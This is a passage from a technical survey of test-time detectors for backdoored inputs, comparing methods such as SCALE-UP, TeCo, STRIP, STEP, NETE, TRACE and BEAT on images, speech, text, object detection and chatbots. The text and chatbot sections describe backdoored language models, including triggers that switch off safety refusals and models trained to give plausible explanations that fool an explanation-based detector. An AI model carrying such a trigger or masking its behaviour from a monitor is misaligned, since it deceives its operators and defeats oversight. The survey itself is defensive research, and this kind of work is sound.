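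Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is a form of label consistency. Suppose a road-sign model labels an image "yield". Of five scaled copies, it labels the first two, multiplied by 3 and 5, "yield", the third "stop", and the last two "speed limit". Two of the five copies keep the original label, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. If the detector flags scores above 0.5, this image passes as benign. A triggered image that kept its label in all five copies would score 1 and be flagged.

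SCALE-UP works with label-only access and needs no benign images. However, with five multipliers, its score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many images tie and small changes to the threshold often have no effect.

Guo and colleagues compared it with STRIP on six attacks:

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
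| BadNets (patch) | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
| Label-consistent (patch, labels unchanged) | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.904 |
| PhysicalBA (patch that can move) | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| TUAP (faint pattern over the whole image) | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| WaNet (warp) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.501 | 0.943 |
| ISSBA (sample-specific) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 |
| Average AUROC | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.745 | 0.905 |

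STRIP matched or slightly outperformed SCALE-UP on most of the patch attacks. SCALE-UP's advantage came from the other three attacks, on which STRIP was weak or no better than chance. Multiplying pixel values leaves every edge in place, which may be why it preserves a warp better than blending images does.

When Guo and colleagues switched the model from ResNet to VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP's AUROC for ISSBA fell from 0.948 to 0.767. They also warn that the method can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suspect that models fit the benign images in these datasets so closely that the labels of these images become very stable too.

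SCALE-UP scored 0.971 on CIFAR-10 and 0.936 on Tiny ImageNet against source-specific triggers. High scores are plausible because multiplying the pixel values would preserve both the trigger and the source object. But both scores match those for ordinary BadNets patches to three decimals, which would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained models. In a later test on TaCT, another source-specific attack, SCALE-UP scored only 0.614.

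### Correcting for classes that are naturally stable

Benign images of some classes keep their labels more often than those of other classes when their pixel values are multiplied, so a single threshold would raise many false alarms on those classes. If the defender has some benign images of each class, SCALE-UP can correct for this using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each class's scores.

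The usual correction is a z-score, which subtracts the mean and divides the result by the standard deviation. The formula that Guo and colleagues print divides only the mean:

$$\text{z-score} = \frac{\text{SPC}(x) - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{printed formula} = \text{SPC}(x) - \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

The two can disagree badly. In this invented example, two images have the same raw score of 0.6 but different predicted classes:

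| Predicted class | Benign mean | Benign standard deviation | z-score | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | −1.4 |
| "Yield" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.4 |

A score of 0.6 is very unusual for "stop" but average for "yield". The z-score reflects this difference, but the printed formula gives both images the same result.

It could be a misprint, but Guo and colleagues say they automatically balance the formula's "two terms", which suggests they meant a subtraction. Anyone implementing the method should check their published code. The correction made little difference in their experiments. Even with 100 benign images per class, it raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet.

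### What SCALE-UP's theorem assumes

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why triggered images keep their labels. They replace the neural network with kernel regression, a simpler method that classifies an input by its similarity to each training image. According to the theorem, as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of benign ones, the model will assign a triggered image to the target class however much its pixel values are multiplied.

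Equal numbers would mean poisoning half of the training set. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%. To see how much this matters, let $N_p$ and $N_b$ be the numbers of poisoned and benign training images, and let $s_p$ and $s_b$ be the multiplied image's average similarity to each group. The proof then amounts to showing that the target class gets a score of at least about

$$\frac{N_p\, s_p}{N_b\, s_b + N_p\, s_p}$$

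If $N_p = N_b$, this exceeds one half whenever the image is more similar to the poisoned images than to the benign ones, and the proof shows (with an approximation) that it is. At a poisoning rate of 10%, there are nine benign images for every poisoned one, so the image would have to be nine times as similar to the poisoned images. At 5%, it would have to be 19 times as similar. The proof doesn't show that the similarities differ by such large factors.

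The conclusion may still hold at realistic rates, because the target class only needs a higher score than each of the other classes, not a score of one half. With ten equally common classes and 10% poisoning, the poisoned images slightly outnumber the benign images of any one class, so a modest advantage in similarity could be enough. But this is a different argument, and making it would require accounting for the image's true class, since a triggered image may be especially similar to other images in that class.

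The theorem also lets pixel values grow without limit, whereas SCALE-UP caps them at 1. It does not cover benign images, whose labels must change under scaling for the detector to work. The evidence for SCALE-UP therefore comes from its experiments.

### When pixels reach their maximum

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that cutting pixel values off at 1 causes errors in both directions. Black pixels stay black under any multiplier, and white pixels are already at the maximum. A mostly black-and-white benign image therefore barely changes, so it keeps its label and looks backdoored.

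The test can also miss a triggered image, because multiplying the pixel values can erase the trigger. On a scale from 0 to 255, multiplying by 3 turns every value of 85 or more into 255, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value of 24 or more. If the trigger is a white square on a mid-grey background, multiplying by 3 makes the background white too, so the trigger disappears, the label changes and the image looks benign. On a nearly black background, the same square would remain visible throughout.

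Hou and colleagues reran SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 using the version with the class correction. It still did well on several attacks, with an AUROC of 0.962 for BadNets and 0.942 for ISSBA. Their BadNets trigger was a black-and-white grid, and its black cells would have survived any multiplier. But the AUROC was only 0.644 for a blended overlay and 0.672 for WaNet, on which Guo and colleagues had reported 0.925 for the same version. (Hou and colleagues print an average of 0.731 over seven attacks, but the seven figures actually average 0.874.)

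False alarms were more common for benign images that really belonged to the attacker's target class. Across eight attacks, SCALE-UP flagged 54% to 94% of these images, compared with 19% to 29% of benign images from other classes. For BadNets the figures were 73% and 29%, or about one benign image in three overall if the ten classes are equally common. A false-alarm rate this high can occur even with an AUROC of 0.962, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold in use.

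Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by amplifying the model instead of the image, since weights have no maximum. They multiply the parameters of the model's later batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, by 1.5. They create five altered models by doing this to progressively more layers, then average the confidence these models give to the original label. Confidence falls for benign images but mostly holds for triggered ones. The AUROC was at least 0.972 on each of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks. However, the method requires the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an interface can't use it.

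### TeCo looks for uneven robustness

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which uses only the model's predicted labels to measure how much an image's robustness varies across kinds of corruption. A backdoor trigger may survive some kinds easily and fail immediately under others, while a benign image tends to withstand most kinds about equally well.

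The detector applies 15 standard image corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at severities from 1 to 5. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and the detector flags images with high scores.

With five corruptions instead of 15, the results for two images might look like this:

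| Image | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | JPEG | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Triggered | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2.45 |

For the benign image, the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, so the standard deviation is √(2/5) = 0.63. For the triggered image, they add up to 30, so it is √(30/5) = 2.45. The triggered image's label changes immediately under noise and contrast, but never under the other three.

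Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model learning a backdoor comes to rely on a simple, repetitive trigger and ignore the rest of the image. Some corruptions mainly affect texture and others mainly affect structure. If a corruption spares the features that make up the trigger, the label stays the same even at high severity, but if it destroys them, the model goes back to classifying the object. A benign image contains many kinds of texture and structure, so a single corruption is unlikely to have no effect on the label or to change it immediately. They present this as a likely explanation and leave a formal theory to future work.

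TeCo therefore doesn't flag an image just because its label is stable. If a trigger still worked under every corruption at every severity, all 15 numbers would be 6, the standard deviation would be 0 and the image would pass. STRIP and SCALE-UP are designed to catch that kind of trigger. An adversarial image whose label changed at severity 1 under every corruption would also score 0.

Detection depends heavily on the mix of corruptions. The three types of noise alone gave an average AUROC of 0.780, and no other single group did better. Noise combined with any one other group gave at least 0.900, while pairs of groups without noise gave at most 0.756. All 15 corruptions together gave 0.945. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the contrast between noise and other kinds of corruption.

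Liu, Li and colleagues tested TeCo on five datasets with two models each, and the AUROC averaged about 0.943. These are four of the ten combinations:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | CIFAR-10, MobileViT | Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet18 | ImageNet subset, Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.911 | 0.682 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Blended overlay | 0.935 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Low-frequency overlay | 0.939 | 0.917 | 0.993 | Not tested |
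| Input-aware (differs by image) | 0.905 | 0.811 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| WaNet | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.985 |
| LIRA (learned, nearly invisible) | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| ISSBA | 0.868 | 0.920 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.985 |

TeCo's results varied less between attacks than STRIP's, though its worst result in the table is on BadNets, the simplest attack. When Hou and colleagues reran TeCo on CIFAR-10, they got 0.998 for BadNets but 0.675 for the blended overlay. They got 1.000 for the source-specific attack TaCT, on which STRIP scored 0.431. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues on all-to-all backdoors in a traffic-sign model, TeCo averaged 0.775, compared with 0.393 for STRIP.

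A more practical problem is false alarms on models that have no backdoor. When Liu, Li and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored traffic-sign models to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of benign images. They suggest first checking with a separate method whether the model is backdoored. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes one that needs only black-box access. It builds candidate triggers, measures how often each one changes the model's output as an attacker would want, and classifies the model as backdoored if it finds one that works.

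### Why published results for STRIP disagree

Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.989 for STRIP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, while Liu, Li and colleagues report 0.790. Hou and colleagues' results make the picture even less clear:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Guo and colleagues | Liu, Li and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.790 | 0.931 |
| Blended overlay | Not tested | 0.726 | 0.453 |
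| Input-aware | Not tested | 0.283 | 0.962 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.469 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

All three teams say they followed STRIP's official code, and they agree that it fails on WaNet and ISSBA. The disagreement over input-aware triggers is even larger than the one over BadNets. Several differences in set-up might contribute:

- **Model.** Guo and colleagues used ResNet-34 and Liu, Li and colleagues used PreActResNet18. With MobileViT, the latter got an even lower figure for BadNets, 0.736.
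- **Trigger.** Guo and colleagues describe a 4 by 4 square of random pixel values. Liu, Li and colleagues took their attack settings from a public benchmark.
- **Training.** Guo and colleagues used no extra data augmentation (random changes to the training images) for BadNets and poisoned 5% to 10% of the data. Liu, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% and again followed the benchmark.
- **Test images.** Guo and colleagues added slightly noisy copies of both the benign and the triggered images to their test set.
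- **Attack success rate.** It was at least 97.7% in Guo and colleagues' models and 95.0% in the BadNets model of Liu, Li and colleagues.

The last difference can explain only a small part of the gap. With 5% of triggers failing, the AUROC would still have been 0.95 if STRIP had ranked every image with a successful trigger above all the benign images and every image with a failed trigger below them.

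The model seems to matter more. Liu, Li and colleagues tested STRIP against the LIRA attack on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on both of their models, but STRIP's AUROC was 0.693 on a WideResNet and 0.993 on a Swin Transformer, and the results barely changed with different random seeds. That difference of 0.3 is larger than the whole disagreement over BadNets. Nobody has varied the model, trigger and training separately for BadNets, so the exact cause of that disagreement remains unknown.

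Liu, Khreishah and colleagues had already reported this kind of instability in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)* (2022). They found that STRIP worked well on its developers' own model but degraded significantly when the architecture or training changed. They attribute this to the random choice of images to blend in, which makes the perturbation's strength hard to control. They were promoting a competing method, but the later results fit their explanation.

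### Counting labels under strong noise

TrojDef replaces the blended images with random noise, whose strength the defender can set precisely. It queries the model on many noisy copies of the image and computes $p_1$, the share that get the most common label, and $p_2$, the share that get the second most common. A large gap between them is suspicious. If six copies get the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, then $p_1$ is 3/6, $p_2$ is 2/6 and the gap is 1/6, which suggests a benign image. If all six got the same label, the gap would be 1.

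Liu, Khreishah and colleagues prove that the gap can separate triggered from benign images if the backdoor works perfectly and the defender knows something about the training data. Real backdoors aren't perfect, so in practice the researchers also apply a nonlinear transformation to the score. They report detection rates above 99.5% at a false-positive rate of 1% in nearly all their experiments. TrojDef matched STRIP on the original STRIP model and did better when they changed the architecture, the training settings or the trigger.

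This test resembles the noise test for adversarial inputs, but the two need different amounts of noise, so they can't share the same noisy copies. A detector for adversarial inputs uses noise weak enough that benign images keep their labels, while TrojDef needs noise strong enough to change the labels of most benign images. Otherwise, benign images would look as stable as triggered ones.

Noise probably won't catch subtler triggers. Guo and colleagues tried a version of SCALE-UP that added increasing amounts of noise instead of multiplying the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.939 for BadNets, but 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. They suspect that faint triggers spread over the whole image are less robust to noise. Their variant differs from TrojDef, but both depend on the trigger surviving noise that the object doesn't. Liu, Khreishah and colleagues describe the trigger as a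 local pattern that works on many different images, which is easier to catch with noise.

### Repainting one region at a time

A method from 2026 looks for the trigger itself. TRIM, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, assumes that removing the trigger will restore the correct label. It works in four steps:

1. A separate model divides the image into regions, and the detector discards the large ones, which probably contain the main object or the background.
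2. The detector repaints each remaining region in turn. It uses an image generator for high-resolution pictures and fills in from neighbouring pixels for small ones.
3. It queries the classifier on each repainted copy and marks the region as suspicious if the label changes.
4. It repaints all the suspicious regions in the original image together and returns the classifier's new label.

TRIM treats a changed label as the warning sign, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP look for a label that stays the same. Those two methods disturb the object and rely on the trigger surviving, while TRIM tries to remove the trigger and leave the object intact. TRIM needs only labels from the classifier and no benign examples. It also stores the regions it has checked, so it can recognise a trigger that appears again without repeating the queries.

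Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM reduced the attack success rate to as low as 1.16%, with up to 87.87% accuracy on benign images. These are the best results from a range of tests, and they measure how well TRIM repairs images. They don't directly show how many benign images it would flag. A changed label is also ambiguous, even after large regions are discarded, because a small region can determine a benign image's label too. For example, a single digit can distinguish one speed-limit sign from another.

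When an image contains several triggers, a dominant one can also hide a weaker one. Repainting the weaker trigger doesn't change the label, so TRIM misses it until TRIM has learned to recognise the dominant one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested blended triggers as well as patches, but a warp like WaNet's should be harder to remove by repainting, since repainting one small region leaves the rest of the image warped.

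## Adapting the tests to text, speech and object detection

The tests described so far perturb an image and compare class labels. Text, speech and photographs of many objects require a different way to perturb the input and often a different way to decide whether two outputs match. Most of the methods below target backdoored inputs, and exceptions are noted.

### Small changes and matching outputs

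A detector can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but it can only change text in whole characters or words. Even a one-word change can reverse the meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "this film is not good". A full paraphrase keeps the meaning, but because it replaces most of the words, it may delete the trigger, which can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical pattern or a writing style. Raising the volume of a speech recording changes every number in it, yet a listener hears the same words.

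Outputs are harder to compare too. Speech recognisers return transcripts, which are often compared by character error rate, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "turn off the alarm", which has 18 characters, changing it to "turn on the alarm" reverses the command but takes only 2 edits, an error rate of 11%. Adding "please" at the start takes 7 edits, or 39%, even though the command stays the same.

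Object detectors return a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A common rule counts two boxes as the same object if their classes match and the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. If a 10 by 10 box moves 2 pixels sideways, the ratio of shared to total area is 80/120, or 0.67, so the old and new boxes still match. If it moves 4 pixels, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the rule counts one object as lost and another as new.

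### Speech: STEP

STEP avoids the comparison problem by testing only models that return a label, such as the speaker's identity or a spoken command. It needs label-only access and some benign recordings. It queries the model on 26 altered copies of each recording, in addition to the original:

- To break the meaning, it mixes the recording with random benign speech at three strengths, five times each. For each strength, it records the share of mixes that change the label. A trigger that dominates the model's decision should keep this share unusually low.
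- To preserve the meaning, it applies 11 distortions, including noise, room echo, low-pass filtering, resampling and changes of speed. For each one, it records whether the label changes. A trigger that depends on a precise sound should fail under some of these, which would make the label unusually fragile.

These measurements give one list of 3 numbers and another of 11. For each list, STEP trains a one-class support vector machine, which learns what benign recordings look like and needs no malicious examples. The setting used lets about 5% of the benign training recordings fall outside the normal region. STEP then rescales the two anomaly scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

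$$s = (1-\beta)\,s_P + \beta\,s_B \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $s_P$ is the score from the meaning-preserving distortions, $s_B$ is the score from the meaning-breaking mixes, and $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances on benign recordings. If the variances are 0.04 and 0.01, β is 0.8. A recording that scores 0.9 on distortions and 0.3 on mixes then gets a combined score of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

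This rule gives more weight to the score that varies less on benign speech. That keeps false alarms down, but it would also give nearly all the weight to a score that hardly responded to anything and so was little use for detection.

The main experiment used seven attacks against a model that recognises 251 speakers, and each attack succeeded at least 95.8% of the time. The equal error rate in the last column is the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed attacks equals the false-positive rate.

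| Attack | Trigger | STRIP AUROC | STEP AUROC | STEP equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | Fixed tone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.51% |
| Ultrasonic | Inaudible high tone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.06% |
| Natural | Environmental sound | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.31% |
| PBSM | Altered pitch and a masking sound | 0.916 | 0.973 | 8.47% |
| JingleBack | Filter over the whole recording | 0.884 | 0.950 | 8.13% |
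| EmoBack | Emotional tone of voice | 0.766 | 0.977 | 6.78% |
| TrojanRoom | Echo of a particular room | 0.762 | 0.957 | 7.53% |
| Average | | 0.904 | 0.979 | 4.54% |

STEP's advantage over STRIP comes from detecting triggers that transform the whole recording. STRIP was already almost perfect at detecting triggers that add a sound, though unlike STEP, it needs the model's output probabilities.

Testing each set of perturbations alone shows why STEP uses both:

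| Perturbations | SineTone | EmoBack | TrojanRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes only | 0.998 | 0.566 | 0.581 |
| Distortions only | 0.895 | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.957 |

The distortions clearly help, but perhaps not for the reason *STEP* gives. The linear one-class support vector machine used here computes a weighted sum of its inputs and flags recordings whose sum is too low. If the inputs are raw zeros and ones, with 1 for a changed label, none of the weights can be negative. Each label change can therefore only make a recording look more normal, so the detector would flag recordings whose labels change too little under distortion, not too much. Centring the inputs first could change this, but *STEP* doesn't mention doing so.

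The results for TeCo, which compares how well an input withstands different corruptions, also suggest that these triggers can withstand corruption better than speech does. TeCo's AUROC was far below 0.5 on six of the seven attacks, which *STEP* attributes to corruptions disrupting benign speech more than the triggers. Reversing TeCo's rule would give an AUROC of 0.952 on TrojanRoom, about as good as STEP's, but only 0.146 on the ultrasonic tone. Anyone who reimplements STEP should check which way the distortion score moves before trusting the explanation.

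SCALE-UP, which multiplies the input's values, scored 0.50 on all seven attacks. Speech models often normalise the volume of each recording before classifying it, which cancels the multiplication. On a speaker-verification system without this step, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98 and STEP scored 0.998. A perturbation can therefore fail because of preprocessing that a black-box defender can't see. A simple check for this is whether the perturbation ever changes the label of a benign input.

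STEP also worked on other models with the same perturbations, although the defender has to collect new responses to benign recordings for each model. Its average AUROC was 0.983 on a different speaker-recognition network, 0.975 on a model for spoken commands, and 0.926 and 0.915 on two simpler command models. *STEP* doesn't state how many benign recordings the reference set contained, so the work needed for a new model is hard to judge.

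Researchers played speech containing triggers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it on three phones. STEP detected every recording that still activated the backdoor. But all 180 recordings contained triggers, so the test did not measure the false-positive rate for benign speech recorded the same way.

### Text: finding the point where the label changes

BBCaL is a label-only detector that makes a series of increasingly altered copies, which it calls counterfactuals, and looks for the first one with a different label. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *BBCaL*, designed it for images and used seven levels of Gaussian noise, starting from zero. They expected three patterns:

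- A trigger made for one specific image stops working almost immediately, so the label changes early.
- A benign image keeps its label until the noise becomes moderately strong.
- A trigger that works on any image survives strong noise, so the label changes late or never.

BBCaL therefore flags images at both ends of the scale. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 0.91 over nine attacks, including 0.95 for both WaNet and ISSBA, on which STRIP fails. Adversarial images would probably change label early too, so an operator couldn't tell from an alarm at that end which threat they were facing.

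The rule as printed would miss images whose label changes at the first added noise. It treats scores from 1 to 6, inclusive, as benign, and these images score 1 or 2, depending on which of the printed definitions one uses. The lower limit has to exclude those scores for the method to catch early changes.

Text has no direct equivalent of faint noise, so applying BBCaL to it means replacing the noise with a series of edits. Edits change the input in coarser steps than noise does, and a single edit can remove the trigger or reverse the meaning. An independent comparison, described below, found that a text version of BBCaL performed very poorly.

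### Text: rewriting a few words and comparing log-probabilities

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, use log-probabilities instead of labels. Their method, NETE, works in four steps:

1. Hide about 10% of the words, in stretches of one or two.
2. Have T5, a language model that can fill gaps, suggest replacements. Repeat this to make about 50 rewritten copies.
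3. Use a GPT-2 model to compute the log-probability of the original and of each copy.
4. Subtract the copies' average from the original's log-probability, adjust for how much the copies vary, and flag the text if the result is low.

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde x_i)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is one of the $k$ rewritten copies. In an invented example, an ordinary review has a log-probability of −80 and its copies average −92, so the difference is 12. A review that an attacker has rewritten as a poem has a log-probability of −110 and its copies average −113, so the difference is only 3. Ordinary text is close to what a language model would predict, so random replacements usually make it less likely. The poem was unlikely to begin with, so replacing a few words lowers its log-probability by less.

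NETE takes its log-probabilities from a separate, ordinary language model and never queries the suspect model. It can therefore check text sent to a model that returns only labels, and can also screen training data. But it measures only whether the text is unusual, so a genuine poem sent to a clean model could look as suspicious as text that activates a backdoor.

Peng and colleagues tested it on fake news, offensive posts and reviews. These are the AUROCs for some of the triggers:

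| Trigger | Fake news (COVID) | Offensive posts (OLID) | Reviews (YELP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Unusual syntax | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Formal style | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Poetic style | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

It does best when the trigger changes the whole text and worst when the trigger is a rare word, as in the simplest attacks. Its results for formal style are also modest on two of the datasets, which makes sense because formal writing is common. An attacker who chose an ordinary style might be hard to catch this way.

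Peng and colleagues report that NETE also detects adversarial texts from TextFooler and TextBugger, two attacks that make small edits to fool a normal classifier. A language model can assign low probability to both adversarial and backdoored texts, even though label consistency tends to move in opposite directions for the two.

If no ordinary model suits a specialised subject, the suspect model can score the text and fill the gaps. The interface must then return log-probabilities for the *input* text, not only for the answer.

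### Text: a comparison on language-model classifiers

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026), Liu and Zou compared several detectors on classifiers built from the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used five datasets and four kinds of trigger, made up of inserted words or sentences.

Groundedness Drift prompts the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how well the summary reflects the input. It computes the share of the summary's content words that appear in the input, and a weighted word similarity between the summary and the closest clause of the input. The score is 1 minus the larger value. Suppose a review reads "the plot drags and the jokes fall flat", but a trigger makes the model answer "positive". If the model summarises the review as "a joyful, uplifting film", none of the content words match and the score is 1. If the summary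 is "the plot drags", the score is 0.

They compared it with three other approaches. ONION removes words one at a time and checks whether a separate language model finds the remaining text more natural. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the suspect model for its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The third was BBCaL, with edits to the text in place of noise. All had a nominal false-positive limit of 5%. The table gives the lowest and highest results over the 20 combinations of dataset and trigger on Qwen:

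| Method | What the suspect model must return | AUROC | Triggered inputs that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | Label and a short explanation | 0.749 to 1.000 | 0% to 50% |
| ONION | Nothing (a separate model scores the text) | 0.358 to 0.986 | 6% to 100% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Label and reasoning | 0.254 to 0.788 | 42% to 100% |
| BBCaL | Labels | 0.068 to 0.580 | 99% to 100% |

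None of these methods needs log-probabilities from the suspect model. ONION uses likelihoods, but like NETE it gets them from another model.

BBCaL did worse than chance in 15 of the 20 cases. Reversing the rule would help with the lowest results but not with those close to 0.5, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether reversing it would help.

BBCaL also has very few possible scores, so ties among benign texts can leave no useful cutoff that keeps false positives within the 5% limit. In these tests it had a false-positive rate of 0% but stopped almost no attacks. It may have failed partly because of how Liu and Zou converted an image method to text, so these results are weak evidence of how BBCaL performs on images.

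Groundedness Drift did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.942 in 19 of the 20 cases on Qwen and at least 0.993 in every case on Mistral. In the remaining Qwen case, which used news articles and a trigger made to read like natural text, the AUROC was 0.749. The method needs only one query, but it also requires 256 benign examples and a model that can explain its answers. It also depends on the attacker having ignored those explanations. When Liu and Zou trained backdoored Qwen models to give plausible explanations for news articles, the AUROC fell to between 0.365 and 0.565.

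They didn't test NETE, and Peng and colleagues used different models and attack settings, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better. The choice probably depends on access to the suspect model, since NETE and ONION can run without it, while Groundedness Drift uses evidence about what the model did with the input.

### Object detection: TRACE

A backdoor can make an object detector report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or do both by mistaking one object for another. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes TRACE, which uses different tests for appearing and vanishing objects.

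To find objects that shouldn't be there, TRACE blends the photograph with 30 backgrounds and measures how much the confidence of each detected object varies. Object detectors rely partly on context, so a car may get a lower confidence against a volcano than on a road. If the model has learned to label a trigger as a "person", its confidence in that label depends less on the background. In one example with faint backgrounds, the variance for such a trigger was only 0.008 (a standard deviation of about 0.09). TRACE scores the photograph by the lowest variance of any detected object and treats a low score as suspicious.

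Some real objects are just as stable. Stop signs have a standard shape and colour, so the model recognises them almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and leaves the object out of the test if the two look similar enough. A patch that the model classifies as a person shouldn't look much like one, so it stays in the test.

This test can't detect an attack that makes an object vanish, because there is no box whose confidence it can measure. TRACE instead pastes stop signs into the photograph at random positions, in 50 rounds. In a benign photograph, the model should recognise the signs with similar confidence wherever they are. Near a trigger that hides objects, confidence in the pasted sign drops sharply. If the sign covers the trigger, hidden objects may reappear. In this test, *high* variation in confidence is suspicious.

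The final score combines the variation from pasted objects, $V_F$, with the variation from new backgrounds, $V_B$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(V_F) - \sigma(V_B) \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The two terms may not affect the score equally. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and the background term can change the score by at most 0.06. $V_F$ also includes newly detected objects and sharp changes between positions, so it could have a larger effect. But in tests on two misclassification attacks, removing either term made detection worse.

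Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on three object detectors. These are the average AUROCs on MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs:

| Object detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | TeCo | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.469 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.554 | 0.457 |
| DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.569 | 0.533 | 0.471 |

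Detector Cleanse, an earlier method for object detection, blends benign features into each object and measures the entropy of the prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods made for classifiers fail because they alter both the objects and the background.

TRACE doesn't need training data, but it needs public background pictures, reference pictures and about 80 extra queries per photograph. Zhang and colleagues say it needs only the model's final decision, but the calculation uses a confidence for every box, so an interface that returns only boxes and class names wouldn't be enough.

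### Open-ended answers: BEAT

A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so exact matching would count "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers. Measuring word overlap would treat "take it with food" and "don't take it with food" as nearly the same. A second language model could judge whether two answers agree, but its mistakes would affect the score.

The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a judge finds that answers agree 80% of the time when the question is unchanged and 75% of the time when it is paraphrased. The paraphrase may have had no effect. A detector therefore has to measure how much answers to an unchanged question vary before it can interpret the variation under perturbation.

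BEAT detects backdoors that switch off a chatbot's safety training when a trigger appears, by testing whether the model refuses a harmful request. It adds a fixed harmful request, called a probe, to the user's input. The model should still refuse the probe if the input is benign, but it becomes more likely to comply if the input contains a trigger. BEAT measures how much the input changes the distribution of responses to the probe and treats a large change as suspicious.

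*Probe before You Talk* (2025), which introduced BEAT, reports an average AUROC above 0.996 across eight backdoor attacks and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo). BEAT also detected jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a normal model's safety training, with an average AUROC above 0.96. Jailbreaks are closer to adversarial inputs than to backdoored ones, but they have the same effect on the probe, so BEAT can flag both by looking for a shift in the same direction.

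BEAT did far worse in a later test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to one kind of backdoor in five models, and it did no better than chance on four. On the fifth, Llama-3B-Instruct, there was some signal, but at a false-positive rate of 5% BEAT caught only 2% of triggered inputs, compared with the roughly 5% that random flagging would have caught.

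Some of the models were base models without safety training, which rarely refuse, so a trigger has few refusals to prevent. On these models, benign inputs changed the response to the probe more than triggered ones did. Missing safety training doesn't explain the poor result on Llama-3B-Instruct, which presumably had learned to refuse. Before using BEAT, an operator should at least check that the model reliably refuses the probe, both on its own and alongside benign inputs. Even then, BEAT can detect only triggers that weaken refusals. A trigger that made a chatbot recommend a particular product, for example, might leave its response to the probe unchanged.

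## Choosing how many queries to make and how strongly to perturb

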